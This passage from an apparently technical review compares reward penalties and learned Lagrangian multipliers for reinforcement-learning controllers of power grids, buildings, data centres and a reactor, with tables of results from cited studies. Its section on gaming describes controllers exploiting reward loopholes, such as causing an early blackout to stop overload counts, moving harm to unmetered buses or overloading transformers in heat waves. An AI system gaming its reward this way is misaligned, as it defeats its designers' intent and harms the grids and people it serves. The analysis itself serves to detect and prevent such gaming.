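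The researchers also tested a standard rule that disconnects load when voltage is low. The rule failed to restore the voltage after one fault that the ordinary learning controller handled. The comparison with current practice is useful, but it doesn't show how little load an optimizer would have needed to disconnect.

### Overloads and islanding in RL2Grid

The transmission grids in RL2Grid are harder to control because a bad sequence of actions can black out the whole network. In the main tasks, the controller changes how the grid is connected, for example by disconnecting a line or moving equipment from one connection point to another within a substation. Marchesini and colleagues require it to keep a grid running for a month, or about 8,000 five-minute steps.

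The benchmark has two violation costs, defined with grid operators. One covers unmet demand and islanding, where part of the grid becomes electrically separate from the rest. At each step, the cost is 1 if generation is below demand, plus 1 if an island exists. Operators need to avoid both at every instant, but the benchmark sums the cost over the episode and sets a budget of zero so that ordinary Lagrangian methods can use it. With a budget of zero, the summed constraint is in theory equivalent to the per-step one, as the first section explained.

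The other cost is the number of lines at each step that are either above their thermal limit or disconnected by the simulator to protect them from overload. The simulator disconnects a line after more than two overloaded steps. A line that is overloaded for three steps and then out of service for ten adds 13 to the episode's total, whether the overload was 1% or 50%. This total must stay below a budget. An early blackout stops the count, so a controller that fails in the first week can have a lower total than one that runs the grid for a month with occasional overloads.

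The constrained tests used a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines, with five training runs per method. PPO without constraints kept the grid running for 74% of the month on average. A simple rule from operators' practice, to do nothing unless a line exceeds 95% of its capacity, raised this to 99%. PPO with a learned multiplier performed poorly under either constraint. It often exceeded the budgets, and its overloads were more severe than those of the controllers without constraints. Marchesini and colleagues suggest that the constraints made the task too hard for it to learn.

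This result favours the reward penalty, because the "unconstrained" controllers are in fact penalised for overloads. Their reward includes the spare capacity on each line, which becomes negative when the line is overloaded, and a fixed penalty for disconnected lines. The researchers chose the weight on this part of the reward by testing 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Their list of tuned settings does not include a step size for the multiplier, so the penalty controllers may have been better tuned.

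The budgets are also unclear. The main text gives zero for islanding, while the appendix gives 50 for islanding and zero for overloads. A budget of 50 for islanding would have no effect, because the episode ends at the first such event and the total cannot exceed 2. The appendix has probably swapped the two labels. If the overload budget was zero, the multiplier may have grown until the controller stopped learning to run the grid.

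Larger grids would not yet give a useful comparison. PPO without constraints or operators' rules kept the tested grids with 36 and 118 substations running for only 4% to 7% of the month. Adding a rule that restores the original connections after each emergency raised this to 18% to 29%. The results include no conventional optimizer, and Marchesini and colleagues note that existing solvers typically can't find the best connections among so many possibilities.

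### What survives the checks

| Study | Several penalty weights? | Same violation measure for both? | How it reports violations | Conventional optimizer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Two | Yes | One total per network | Yes |
| Qu and colleagues | One | No | Share of steps and buses, worst bus | No |
| Akter and Nazaripouya | Not stated | Not stated | Share of readings, largest deviation | No |
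| Vu and colleagues | One | No | Voltage curves at four buses | No, but a standard rule |
| Marchesini and colleagues | Three | No | Overload totals and severity | No |

All five studies used simulations. They support the claim that a learned multiplier can keep violations very low on small and medium-sized distribution networks without a search for the right penalty weight. The RL2Grid result shows that this doesn't hold for every grid task. Results from Chen's optimizer also show that penalty controllers with hand-picked weights can leave avoidable violations.

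The power-grid comparisons don't show that constrained training produces better controllers than a well-chosen penalty. In Qu and colleagues' tests, the same multiplier method could succeed or fail depending on the violation cost, so a comparison that also changes the cost is weak evidence about the multiplier's effect. Chen kept the cost the same, but the penalty controllers trained too poorly to show how well a good fixed weight could perform.

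Researchers could help separate these explanations by training a constrained controller, then using its final multiplier, or an average if it is still oscillating, as the fixed weight for a penalty controller with the same algorithm, violation cost and seeds. If the two controllers performed equally well, the multiplier's benefit would come from finding the weight. If the constrained controller still did better, the benefit would come from how the multiplier changed during training.

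## Comparisons on cooling, heating and power plants

The power-grid studies left open whether a penalty controller would match a constrained one if its weight were fixed at the constrained controller's final multiplier. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, ran almost exactly this test on a simulated heat pump. The fixed-weight controllers broke the temperature limits less than the constrained ones. Both types used far more energy than controllers with a moderate weight.

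### A heat pump at many fixed weights

The controller heats a family house in Brussels with 192 square metres of floor, a 15-kilowatt heat pump and underfloor heating, but no cooling. Every 15 minutes it sets how hard the compressor works. The permitted temperature band is centred on 22.5 °C. It extends 0.5 to 3 degrees either side when the family is at home and 3 to 10 degrees otherwise, with the exact widths drawn at random for each episode. Violations are measured in kelvin-hours, so two degrees outside the band for three hours counts as six.

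Liebeskind and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, SAC and DDPG, at twelve fixed weights from 0.02 to 2 and at a fixed weight of 100. They also trained a Lagrangian version of each, with a budget of zero and the multiplier capped at 100. They compared these with a predictive controller that used a model of the house to plan 24 hours ahead. They ran the controller at the same twelve weights and at 1,000, which is high enough to act as an exact penalty. They trained every learner with five seeds and tuned its training settings separately, so the study passes most of the fairness checks that the grid comparisons failed.

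The table gives averages over three two-week test periods outside summer.

| Controller | Energy (kWh per m²) | Violation (kelvin-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Existing controller | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| Predictive, w = 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC, w = 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG, w = 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| SAC, w = 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
| DDPG, w = 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| Predictive, hard limit | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC with multiplier | 2.81 | 7.5 |
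| DDPG with multiplier | 2.76 | 12.7 |

The Lagrangian learners used 33% (SAC) and 30% (DDPG) more energy than the same algorithms at w = 2, and their violations were 43% and 11% lower, respectively. DDPG's reduction is well within the variation between seeds, which has a standard deviation of about 6 kelvin-hours, so its extra energy use may not have improved comfort.

Both Lagrangian learners also used 11% to 13% more energy than the existing controller. The learners at w = 2 used about 15% less energy than the existing controller and had less than a quarter of its violation. Half of the existing controller's violation occurred in the two hours after the permitted band changed, because the controller has no forecasts and can't warm the house in advance.

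### Why the multiplier stopped only at its cap

An episode can start with the house already outside the band, and a plant without cooling can't bring down a temperature that is too high. Every policy therefore has some violation. With a budget of zero, the multiplier can only rise (see the section on how multipliers move), and in all ten runs it ended at its cap of 100. The measured violation was still above the budget. The cap then served as a fixed weight, so the gap in energy use depends on the cap that Liebeskind and colleagues chose, as they acknowledge.

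The cap of w = 100 is extreme under the study's scaling. At a weight of w, the reward penalizes one kelvin-hour outside the band as much as 4w kilowatt-hours of electricity use by the whole house, which is 8 kilowatt-hours at w = 2 and 400 at w = 100. The house uses about 405 kilowatt-hours in two weeks under SAC at w = 2, so at the cap one kelvin-hour outside the band counts nearly as much as two weeks of heating.

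The Lagrangian learners ended training with a multiplier of 100, but they did much worse on that final objective than learners with a fixed weight of 100. The two DDPG versions used similar amounts of energy, but the fixed-weight version had less than half the violation. With SAC, the fixed weight halved the violation and used about 10% more energy. Converting violations to energy at the multiplier's cap of 100 gives a total of 11.0 kWh per square metre for fixed-weight SAC and 18.4 for the Lagrangian version. For DDPG, the totals are 13.6 and 29.1.

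How the researchers chose training settings probably explains part of this. For the fixed-weight learners, they picked the settings that scored best at that weight. For the Lagrangian learners, they picked those with the lowest energy use among settings whose violation was no worse than the existing controller's. That threshold is easy to meet, so the search favoured saving energy over reducing violations. The Lagrangian learners also spent early training at lower multipliers. The comparison gives no sign that a moving multiplier helped, but it doesn't prove that it did harm.

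### What the last kelvin-hour costs

Because the study covers so many weights, it also measures the shadow price of comfort. The average shadow price between two weights is the extra energy used divided by the violation avoided. The table converts the published figures to kilowatt-hours for the whole house.

| Interval | Extra electricity per kelvin-hour avoided |
|---|---|
| Neighbouring weights between 0.05 and 0.4 | 0.08 to 0.6 kWh |
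| Neighbouring weights between 0.375 and 2 | Up to 6.5 kWh |
| Predictive control, from w = 2 to the hard limit | 13 kWh |
| SAC, from w = 2 to the learned multiplier | 25 kWh |
| DDPG, from w = 2 to the learned multiplier | 75 kWh |

At the lowest weights, the policy that earns the highest reward is not to heat at all. The violation then reaches 2,390 kelvin-hours in two weeks, an average of about 7 degrees outside the band. Most of the change in energy use happens between weights of roughly 0.05 and 0.4. From 0.375 to 2, the learners' energy use rises by only 5% (SAC) and 9% (DDPG), while their violation falls by a factor of about seven. Readers can learn little about penalties from results at one weight unless they know where that weight lies relative to this range.

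The predictive controller gives a better idea of how much energy comfort requires in this house. Moving from w = 2 to the hard limit raised its energy use by 7%, compared with about 30% for the learners. It also had less violation than every learner except SAC at w = 100, which needed 35% more energy to avoid another half a kelvin-hour. Much of the learners' extra energy use was therefore avoidable, even under a strict limit.

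Missing information is a likely cause. The predictive controller estimates wall and floor temperatures and receives exact forecasts of the heat given off by people and appliances, while the learners have neither. At a high weight they therefore need a wider safety margin, which takes more heating.

At w = 2, the three algorithms differed by at most 2% in energy use, so the weight mattered more than the choice between learning and planning. The predictive controller generally offered better trade-offs in the two cold test periods, and SAC did in the mildest one. These results come from one simulated house in one climate, with perfect weather forecasts.

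A budget above zero would let the multiplier settle, though Liebeskind and colleagues note that this is a different requirement from a budget of zero. Some operators may prefer it. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (Shi and Jones, 2026) lets the operator state the budget directly in kelvin-hours. It cites an earlier predictive controller that aimed for an average violation rate of 5% in a real campus building and used 20.5% less energy than the default controller.

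### One weight for many buildings

Shadow prices also differ between days and between buildings. In *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024), the tuned price of discomfort was higher on a day that averaged −8.6 °C than on one that averaged 4.8 °C, although the simulated share of dissatisfied occupants was about 10% on both. A designer who tuned the price in mild weather would have set it too low for cold weather.

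*The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition, open until January 2027, in which one program must control simulated commercial buildings it has never seen. Entrants receive six training buildings, each with weather from five places. The organizers score each entry on six other buildings with weather from five other places.

The score, where lower is better, adds up 0.6 times the comfort loss, 0.2 times the energy cost and 0.2 times the carbon emissions at each five-minute step. Comfort loss is zero while every occupied zone is within its temperature band. Outside the band, it grows in proportion to the deviation up to 5 degrees and with the square of the deviation beyond that. The official score is therefore a reward penalty with a fixed weight, which might suggest that the controller should use a penalty too.

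Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, tested that assumption, first with predictive control. At each step, their program predicts every zone's temperature five minutes ahead and chooses the airflow, air temperature and heating. The hard version chooses only among actions that should keep every zone within its band. If no such action exists, it minimizes the violation first and the cost second. The soft version can choose any action, but adds a linear penalty for violations to the cost, with a weight in watts per degree for each zone. Both versions use the same model and solver.

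The researchers ran both on the challenge's 30 training scenarios and on 48 more buildings made with its building generator. The table gives the average score per step in thousandths, with the part due to comfort in brackets.

| Controller | 30 training scenarios | 48 unseen buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Hard limit | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
| Penalty, w = 100,000 | 8.50 (0.16) | 11.06 (0.59) |
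| Penalty, w = 10,000 | 8.48 (0.16) | 11.49 (1.10) |
| Penalty, w = 3,000 | 9.14 (1.04) | 52.97 (44.75) |
| Penalty, w = 1,000 | 142.2 (137.5) | 630.9 (629.0) |

On the training scenarios, a penalty weight of 10,000 or more gives practically the same result as the hard limit, as the theory of exact penalties predicts. Lowering the penalty weight from 10,000 to 3,000 reduces the energy and carbon part of the score by 0.22 and increases the unweighted comfort loss by 1.47. Each extra unit of comfort loss therefore saves about 0.15 units of energy and carbon, which is the average shadow price over this interval. The score weights each unit of comfort loss at 0.6, which is 3.9 times the unrounded saving, so staying within the band gives a better score.

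A designer who chose the penalty weight that scored best on the training scenarios would pick 10,000, which scores 0.2% better than the hard limit there but 3.9% worse on the unseen buildings. Only 6 of the 48 buildings lost more than 1%. Losses averaged 11.6% in Phoenix, 4.9% in Minneapolis and 3.8% in Fairbanks, while results in Atlanta, Denver and Singapore did not change. A weight of 3,000 looks tolerable on the training scenarios, where it scores 7.5% worse than the hard limit, but it scores almost five times as badly on the unseen buildings.

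Chen and colleagues conclude that the shadow price is higher in some of the unseen buildings. Repeating their calculation for the unseen buildings, between weights of 100,000 and 10,000, gives an average of only about 0.09. An average over 48 buildings can be low even when a few have high shadow prices, and those few determine whether a weight is safe.

The tuned weight failed to transfer, but the penalty with w = 100,000 matched the hard limit on both sets of buildings. For a predictive controller that solves each step's problem accurately, a very large weight does not worsen performance, so there is little reason to search for a smaller one. The heat-pump results suggest that this doesn't hold for learned controllers, whose energy use rose sharply at w = 100.

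The ranking also depends on how much the operator values comfort. Chen and colleagues rescored the same training runs with smaller comfort weights. At a weight of 0.2, the hard limit still did as well as the best penalty. At 0.06, a penalty with w = 3,000 scored 1.8% better than the hard limit, and at 0.006, one with w = 1,000 scored 28% better. A penalty scores better once the comfort weight falls below comfort's shadow price of about 0.15. This applies to a comfort band that the operator would relax to save energy, but not to a limit that protects equipment.

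Both versions plan only one step ahead, which limits these findings. They follow fixed rules for heating a building before people arrive and letting it cool at night, so the experiment doesn't show how they would compare if they planned these changes themselves.

### Learning with a penalty, a multiplier or a projection

Chen and colleagues used PPO for the learned controllers. The policy sets the airflow and heating in each zone. All versions receive the same information from the zone model but differ in how they treat the comfort band.

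- The fixed-penalty version uses the official score as its reward, so comfort keeps its weight of 0.6.
- The Lagrangian version multiplies that weight by λ, which starts at 1 and has a cap of 100. The threshold for raising λ is 0.3 thousandths per step in the comfort part of the training score.
- The projected version replaces each action with the nearest one that the model predicts will keep the zone within its band. If no action would, it leaves the policy's choice unchanged.

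The next table shows the score on four test scenarios, again in thousandths with the comfort part in brackets. Figures up to 400,000 steps are averages over three runs, and later figures over two.

| Training steps | Fixed penalty | Multiplier | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 92.3 (21.9) | 93.2 (21.3) | 61.4 (0.14) |
| 150,000 | 68.8 (11.3) | 67.1 (8.7) | 54.0 (0.12) |
| 400,000 | 49.9 (5.7) | 46.6 (2.2) | 43.7 (0.10) |
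| 1.2 million | 48.7 (10.1) | 37.8 (0.6) | 40.0 (0.12) |
| 3 million | 47.1 (21.2) | 28.0 (1.6) | 57.2 (0.13) |

The projected learner stays within the comfort band from the start, while the other two initially have about 150 times as much comfort loss. Its early training can go toward reducing energy use and carbon emissions, while about half of the others' early improvement comes from learning to keep people comfortable. At 400,000 steps, or about 46 months of building operation, the projected learner still has the best average. But its individual runs range from 33 to 52 and overlap with those of the other learners, so only the difference in comfort is clear.

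With longer training, the Lagrangian learner outperforms the projected one. The two Lagrangian runs finished at 21 and 35, and the two projected runs at 58 and 56. The projected learner began to get worse after about 1.3 million steps, entirely because its energy use and emissions rose. Its comfort loss hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues have not found the cause of this decline. They rule out the optimizer restart at 1.2 million steps because the decline developed gradually and appeared in the training data as well as in the tests. The policy's random variation was shrinking at the time, which rules out exploration. The decline may occur because PPO updates the policy as if the plant had carried out the action the policy chose, when the plant actually carried out the projected one. If several choices project onto the same safe action, they earn the same reward, and the algorithm gets no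 useful information about which to prefer.

The Lagrangian runs did not settle either. The multiplier rose throughout training, reaching 61 in one run and 50 in the other, because the comfort loss fell below its threshold only on simulated days when the building was almost empty. The effective price of comfort was then 30 to 37 per unit, at least 200 times the shadow price measured with predictive control, so a learned multiplier can be a poor estimate of a shadow price. The predictive controller's comfort loss averaged 0.16 thousandths on the training scenarios, well under the threshold of 0.3, so the budget was achievable on average. The learner did not meet it while it was still exploring, so λ kept rising.

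Comfort got worse on the test scenarios even as the multiplier rose. Between 1.2 and 3 million steps, the comfort part of the test score, where lower is better, rose from 0.6 to 1.6 thousandths. It kept falling in training, so the training log alone would not have shown the problem.

The fixed-penalty learner never learned to stay within the band, although in theory the best policy for its reward does, because its penalty weight of 0.6 is about four times the shadow price. Chen and colleagues suspect that the reward gave too little information. All zones in a building share one reward per step, which makes it hard to tell which zone's action caused a violation, and a growing multiplier makes violations stand out more. If that is right, a larger fixed weight might have had the same effect. They tested only the official weight, so the experiment doesn't show that the multiplier had to be learned.

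All the learned controllers performed much worse than predictive control. On the challenge's hidden buildings, after 1.2 million training steps, the fixed-penalty, Lagrangian and projected learners scored 58.5, 35.4 and 49.9 thousandths (lower is better). The hard and soft predictive controllers scored 11.85 and 11.84. The choice between a penalty and a constraint made a large difference to the learned controllers but almost none to predictive control.

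### Two limits that pull against each other

The case for learned multipliers in data centres goes back at least to *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The plant it studies cools servers with outside air in a hot, humid climate. Damp air combines with pollutants to corrode the equipment, so the supply air has a limit on relative humidity as well as on temperature. Mixing in hot exhaust air lowers the relative humidity but raises the temperature. The cooling coil does the reverse and uses a lot of energy.

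In earlier work, the researchers subtracted temperature and humidity violations from the reward with constant weights. They argue that a controller trained this way may minimize only energy or only violations, and that suitable weights are hard to find for each pair of limits. They therefore replaced the constant weights with a learned multiplier for each limit. They compared the two methods in a simulation based on measurements from a test facility, using temperature limits of 32, 35 and 40 °C and humidity limits of 65% and 80%.

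With the strictest limits, 32 °C and 65% humidity, the constrained controller ended training with less excess humidity than the penalty controller but used more cooling power. With looser limits, it used less power while average temperature and humidity stayed within bounds. Its training was also more stable. In the final test with the strictest limits, all the controllers, including a simple rule that adjusts the equipment step by step, met the humidity limit on average but missed the temperature limit, though the constrained controller came closest to meeting it.

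The claim about constant weights goes further than this evidence. Le and colleagues tried only one pair, with a weight of 2 on each limit. A weight too low for the strict limits would be expected to produce lower energy use and more violations under them, and trying a second or third pair would have tested this explanation. The discount factors also differed, at 0.99 for the penalty controller and 0.5 for the constrained one. With one-minute steps, anything more than ten minutes ahead had almost no effect on the constrained controller's decisions.

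Their multiplier also depends on the average temperature over the last 50 minutes rather than on the violation cost, so a cool spell can offset a hot one. The test results are averages too, so they don't show how long either controller exceeded a limit.

Le and colleagues had previously tested a predictive controller that met the limits with the lowest energy use, but it took over nine minutes on average to choose each action, and the plant needed one every minute. The heat-pump study's predictive controller took about four seconds for a 15-minute step. Speed is therefore a weaker argument for learned controllers than it was in 2020, at least for plants as simple as a single heat pump.

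### Learned multipliers on a simulated reactor

*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (Sun, Khairy and colleagues, 2024) studies a 320-megawatt nuclear reactor design cooled by molten salt. The controller adjusts the plant's power to follow grid demand. Large changes in power alter temperatures in a secondary cooling loop, and repeated temperature swings wear out components. The plant therefore has a lower limit on the temperature at one end of a heat exchanger and an upper limit at the other. The violation cost is 1 for each limit broken at each step, however large the breach.

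Each limit has its own multiplier, which starts at zero and can rise but never fall. This prevents the multiplier from oscillating but also makes any overshoot permanent. The researchers compared the result with five controllers that applied the same fixed weight to both limits.

| Weights | Combined score | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | −251.8 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | −1,600.3 | 37.0% |
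| 0.2 | −746.0 | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | −261.9 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | −258.4 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | −273.0 | 0.49% |

The combined score reflects how closely the plant follows demand and how often it breaks a limit, and higher is better. The learned multipliers did best on both measures, but their margin over a fixed weight of 0.4 is small. They broke a limit 0.15% of the time, compared with 0.33% for the fixed weight, or roughly three steps against seven in an episode of 2,250.

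Sun and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so a difference of this size could be due to chance. The fixed-weight results suggest such noise, since raising the weight from 0.4 to 0.5 increased violations when it should have reduced them. Unlike the fixed versions, the learned version could also give the two limits different weights. The choice of network had a much larger effect. Keeping the learned multipliers but switching to a network with a memory of earlier states raised the share of time in violation to 8%.

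When the multiplier was fixed at 0.1, a poor guess, the plant violated its constraints more than a third of the time. The learned multipliers ended close to the best fixed values, so the researchers didn't have to find those values themselves.

These results come from a fast approximation of the plant, because a full simulation of one change in power takes days. When Sun and colleagues moved the trained controller to the detailed simulator, it followed demand well until a temperature came close to its limit. Its power setting then oscillated and destabilized other parts of the plant, even though the researchers had restricted how far the setting could move in one step. They attribute this to training data that contained only smooth changes in power. Changing the weight or multiplier would not have corrected the approximation.

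### Why the multipliers ended in such different places

In all four studies the learned multiplier acts as a way to set a weight, and its value depends on where it ends up.

| Plant | Fixed weights tried | Final multiplier | Result at a fixed weight of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat pump | Twelve from 0.02 to 2, and 100 | 100, the cap | Less violation, equal or higher energy use |
| Challenge buildings | The official weight only | 50 and 61, still rising | Not tested |
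| Data centre | 2 on each limit | Not stated | Not tested |
| Reactor | Five from 0.1 to 0.5 | Close to 0.4 or 0.5 | Slightly more violation |

The two studies that tested a fixed penalty weight near the learned multiplier's final value found no clear advantage in learning the multiplier. The fixed weight did better in the heat-pump study and the multiplier did slightly better in the reactor study, but both comparisons had other differences that could explain the gap. The two studies that attribute a larger improvement to the multiplier each tested only one fixed weight.

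Much of the rest depends on whether the controller could meet its budget. The reactor controller could nearly always avoid violations by following demand less closely. Once it had learned to do so, the growth of its multipliers slowed at values not far above what was needed. No policy could keep the heat pump within its budget of zero, and the office-building learner exceeded its budget while exploring. In both cases, the final multiplier reflects the cap or the length of training more than the cost of comfort.

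Too high a multiplier also had different effects in the two cases. In the challenge buildings, the Lagrangian learner kept improving as λ passed 50, perhaps because the comfort signal had been too weak. On the heat pump, fixed weights of 2 already gave good control, and the multiplier's rise to 100 mainly increased the energy bill. Designers can check whether the multiplier is too high by comparing its results with those of a few moderate fixed weights. On the heat pump, this check would have shown that a weight less than a tenth of the final multiplier provided most of the comfort.

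## Whether constraints are harder to game

Gaming means scoring well on the specified reward or constraint while defeating the designer's intent. Tessler and colleagues began their 2018 case for learned multipliers by writing that agents often exploit loopholes and errors in the reward, and that constraints may solve this. Their robot experiments don't test the claim, because they constrained motor torque, which a simulator measures exactly.

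A learned multiplier changes how heavily violations are penalized, but the designer still defines what counts as a violation. A constraint can therefore correct a penalty that is too low, but not a definition that omits or misjudges part of the harm. The table applies this distinction to five ways of gaming an infrastructure controller.

| What the controller does | Example | Effect of a constraint |
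|---|---|---|
| Breaks a limit because the gain exceeds the penalty | A battery overloads a transformer when power prices spike | Closes the route if the budget is zero and achievable, and the multiplier can rise far enough |
| Uses permitted violations where they do most harm | All of a transformer's permitted overload falls in a heat wave | Narrows the route by limiting the total |
| Causes harm that the violation cost misses | Voltage drops at a bus that has no meter | Leaves the route open |
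| Ends the episode early | A blackout stops the count of overloads | Leaves the route open and can make it more attractive |
| Moves the harm to another quantity | Disconnecting customers restores the voltage | Leaves the route open unless the other quantity has its own limit |

### When breaking the limit pays

Suppose a controller earns reward equal to the revenue from selling a battery's power through a transformer, and the designer subtracts $50 for each megawatt-hour above the transformer's rating. When power sells for $40 per megawatt-hour, overloading the transformer lowers the reward. When the price reaches $300, each extra megawatt-hour adds $250 to the reward, so the policy with the highest reward overloads the transformer whenever it can. More training only makes the controller find this policy more reliably. If each extra megawatt-hour does $50 of damage, overloading is the right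 choice, and the controller is gaming the reward only if the damage is greater than the penalty.

With a constraint whose budget is zero, the multiplier keeps rising as long as any overload remains, so it passes $300 if the training data include prices that high. Overloading the transformer during price spikes is then no longer profitable, provided some policy can avoid overloads and the multiplier's cap is high enough. A cap of $100 would leave the transformer overloaded during every price spike, even with a budget of zero. In the heat-pump study by Liebeskind and colleagues, the multiplier ended at its cap.

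A budget above zero permits some violations, and the controller uses them in the hours when they add most to the reward. For a transformer, those may also be the hours when an overload does the most harm, since hot weather can raise both power demand and insulation wear. Suppose the transformer may run overloaded for an average of ten hours a year. An overloaded hour earns $50 in spring and $300 in a heat wave, but ages the insulation eight times as much in the heat wave. If the constraint counts every overloaded hour equally, the policy that earns the most uses all ten hours in the heat wave, which ages the insulation as much as 80 overloaded hours in spring.

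A reward penalty of $100 per hour would also lead the controller to overload the transformer in the heat wave, but with no limit on the total hours. If overloading is profitable for 40 hours of the heat wave, the controller does it for all 40. The constraint reduces the damage by three quarters, but the damage still occurs during the heat wave.

To change when the controller overloads, the designer has to change the violation cost. If an hour of overloading in the heat wave has a violation cost of 8, it earns $37.50 per unit of cost, compared with $50 in spring, so the controller uses its allowance in spring. The same corrected cost would also improve a reward penalty. At a weight of $40 per unit, overloading would be profitable in spring but not in the heat wave.

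### When the violation cost misses the harm

Suppose a feeder has a meter at one bus but not at another. The metered bus is 0.01 per unit below its voltage limit, and the controller has three options.

| Action | Operating cost | Shortfall at the metered bus | Shortfall at the unmetered bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Move load to the unmetered branch | 1 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Switch on a capacitor | 2 | 0 | 0 |

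The designer wants the controller to use the capacitor. With a reward penalty on the metered shortfall, the controller does nothing when the weight is below 100 and moves the load when it is above 100. With a constraint that has a budget of zero, it also moves the load. No weight or multiplier makes it choose the capacitor, because both remedies reduce the metered shortfall equally and moving the load is cheaper.

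In this example, the constraint gives a worse result than a weak penalty. The controller with the weak penalty leaves a voltage shortfall of 0.01 per unit, while the constrained controller creates a shortfall of 0.03 per unit at the unmeasured bus. If the violation cost covered both buses, the controller would choose the capacitor under a constraint or any penalty weight above 200.

A violation cost can also cover every bus but ignore how severe each violation is. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark of power-system tasks, has a distribution task whose violation cost is the number of buses outside the voltage band in each half-hour. A bus just below the band counts the same as one far below it, so once a bus is out of band, the controller has no reason to limit how low its voltage goes. The benchmark includes a learned multiplier among its baselines, but a multiplier can only raise the penalty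 for each bus out of band.

Even when the cost is specified correctly, the training algorithm relies on an estimate of it, which can be too low. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2026) identify underestimated long-run costs as a key cause of violations during training. If the algorithm underestimates a policy's cost, the policy appears both rewarding and compliant, so training moves towards it. Their method records risky regions and adds an extra cost when the agent returns to them. They report far fewer violations with similar rewards. The method requires a record of earlier violations, so it would not help with a bus that has no meter.

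### Operating at the edge of the measured limit

A constraint binds when relaxing it would allow a higher reward. The best policy then uses the whole allowance, which for a limit that applies at every step usually means holding the plant at the limit. In the distribution task of *PowerZooJax*, reducing power losses often pushes voltages closer to the edges of the allowed band. If the controller holds a bus at a reading of 0.950 per unit and the meter reads 0.005 too high, the true voltage stays at 0.945.

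Random errors can also do harm, because the controller doesn't choose settings at random. Suppose the model predicts that two fan settings would each hold a hall at its 27 °C ceiling, but one would really hold it at 26.5 °C and the other at 27.5 °C. The warmer setting normally uses less energy, so a controller that minimizes energy chooses it. Over many such choices, the controller will tend to pick settings whose temperature the model underestimates.

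A linear penalty with a large enough weight holds the plant at the same edge as a hard constraint, so it offers no more protection. Penalties that start inside the permitted band leave some room for error. The barrier functions for voltage control described earlier are lowest at the nominal voltage, so they favor keeping the voltage away from the edges even when every reading is acceptable. A designer who prefers a constraint can get a similar margin by tightening the limit.

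### Ending the episode

Grid2Op, a simulator that the French transmission operator RTE proposed for research on grid control, ends an episode early if the grid blacks out or any demand goes unmet. In *Graph-Enhanced Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Agents for Efficient Power Grid Topological Control*, Anguiano-Batanero, Fernández and Barbero (2025) warn that an agent may crash the grid early to stop negative rewards from accumulating. They raise this as a risk in designing the reward, not as something they observed.

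A fixed penalty for failure reduces the risk if it is large enough. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, lists the rewards used by several controllers for this kind of task. One gives −200 when the grid fails and otherwise rewards spare line capacity and subtracts 50 times each line's fractional overload. A line 10% over its rating subtracts 5 per step. Ignoring discounting and the reward for spare capacity, an overload of that size would score worse than a blackout if it lasted more than 40 steps, or three hours and 20 minutes at five minutes per step.

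A constraint on total overloads can favour an early blackout. Suppose that keeping the grid running through a difficult week produces at least 60 overloads, however good the controller is, and the budget is 20. Every policy that keeps the grid running all week then breaks the constraint, while a policy that causes a blackout after five overloads satisfies it, because the count stops at the blackout. As the multiplier on the constraint rises, the reward for keeping the grid running matters less, and training moves towards policies that cause an early blackout. RL2Grid's count of overloads also stops at a blackout.

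The designer can prevent this by changing the measure so that, after a blackout, every line counts as overloaded for each step left in the week. With 20 lines and 1,000 steps remaining, the blackout would add 20,000 to the total. Measuring and constraining the probability of a blackout would also help.

Fixed-length episodes can create a similar problem. *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward that counts energy flowing from the grid into a battery as a loss and energy flowing out as a gain. Over a long period the two nearly cancel, and the difference approximates the energy lost in the battery. If a designer used this reward in 24-hour episodes, the controller could raise its score by emptying the battery before each episode ends. Requiring a certain charge level at the end of the episode would prevent this, but a voltage constraint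 would not.

### When termination weakens other penalties

Some methods enforce a constraint by reducing future rewards instead of adding a penalty. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) uses one such method, Constraints as Terminations, to train a simulated four-legged robot with an arm. At each step, the algorithm computes a termination probability δ that grows with the size of the violation, then multiplies the reward at that step and every later step by 1 − δ. For soft constraints, δ can reach 25%, while any breach of a hard constraint sets it to 100% and removes all further reward.

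Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out a flaw that appears when the reward also contains penalties. Suppose the reward at one step is

r = task reward − w·ψ

where ψ is something the designer wants to discourage, such as the power used by the joints. After a violation, the agent receives (1 − δ) times this amount. The factor shrinks the penalty on ψ along with the task reward, so using power costs less exactly when the robot is breaking a limit. The two often go together, because the fast movements that break speed and torque limits also use the most power. A hard violation removes the penalty on power completely.

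The effect is strongest when total rewards are negative. The cooling plant's reward is minus the energy it uses. If the plant uses 1 unit per step and 100 steps remain, the expected return is −100. A brief violation with δ = 0.25 raises it to −75, so the controller gains 25 units by overheating the hall once. This is a milder form of the problem with ending episodes early.

The argument is weaker when total rewards stay positive, because a violation then lowers the return. If the task reward is 5 and the power penalty is 2, a violation with δ = 0.25 reduces the step's reward from 3 to 2.25. But while the limit is broken, each further unit of power penalty reduces the reward by only 0.75 instead of 1, so the controller has less incentive to save power.

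They fix this by making every part of the reward positive. Instead of subtracting power use, they add a bonus of exp(−ψ/μ), which is 1 when ψ is zero and falls towards zero as ψ grows, at a rate set by the constant μ. Any violation then reduces the return. In the cooling simulator by Chervonyi and colleagues, the basic reward is already positive at any level of power use.

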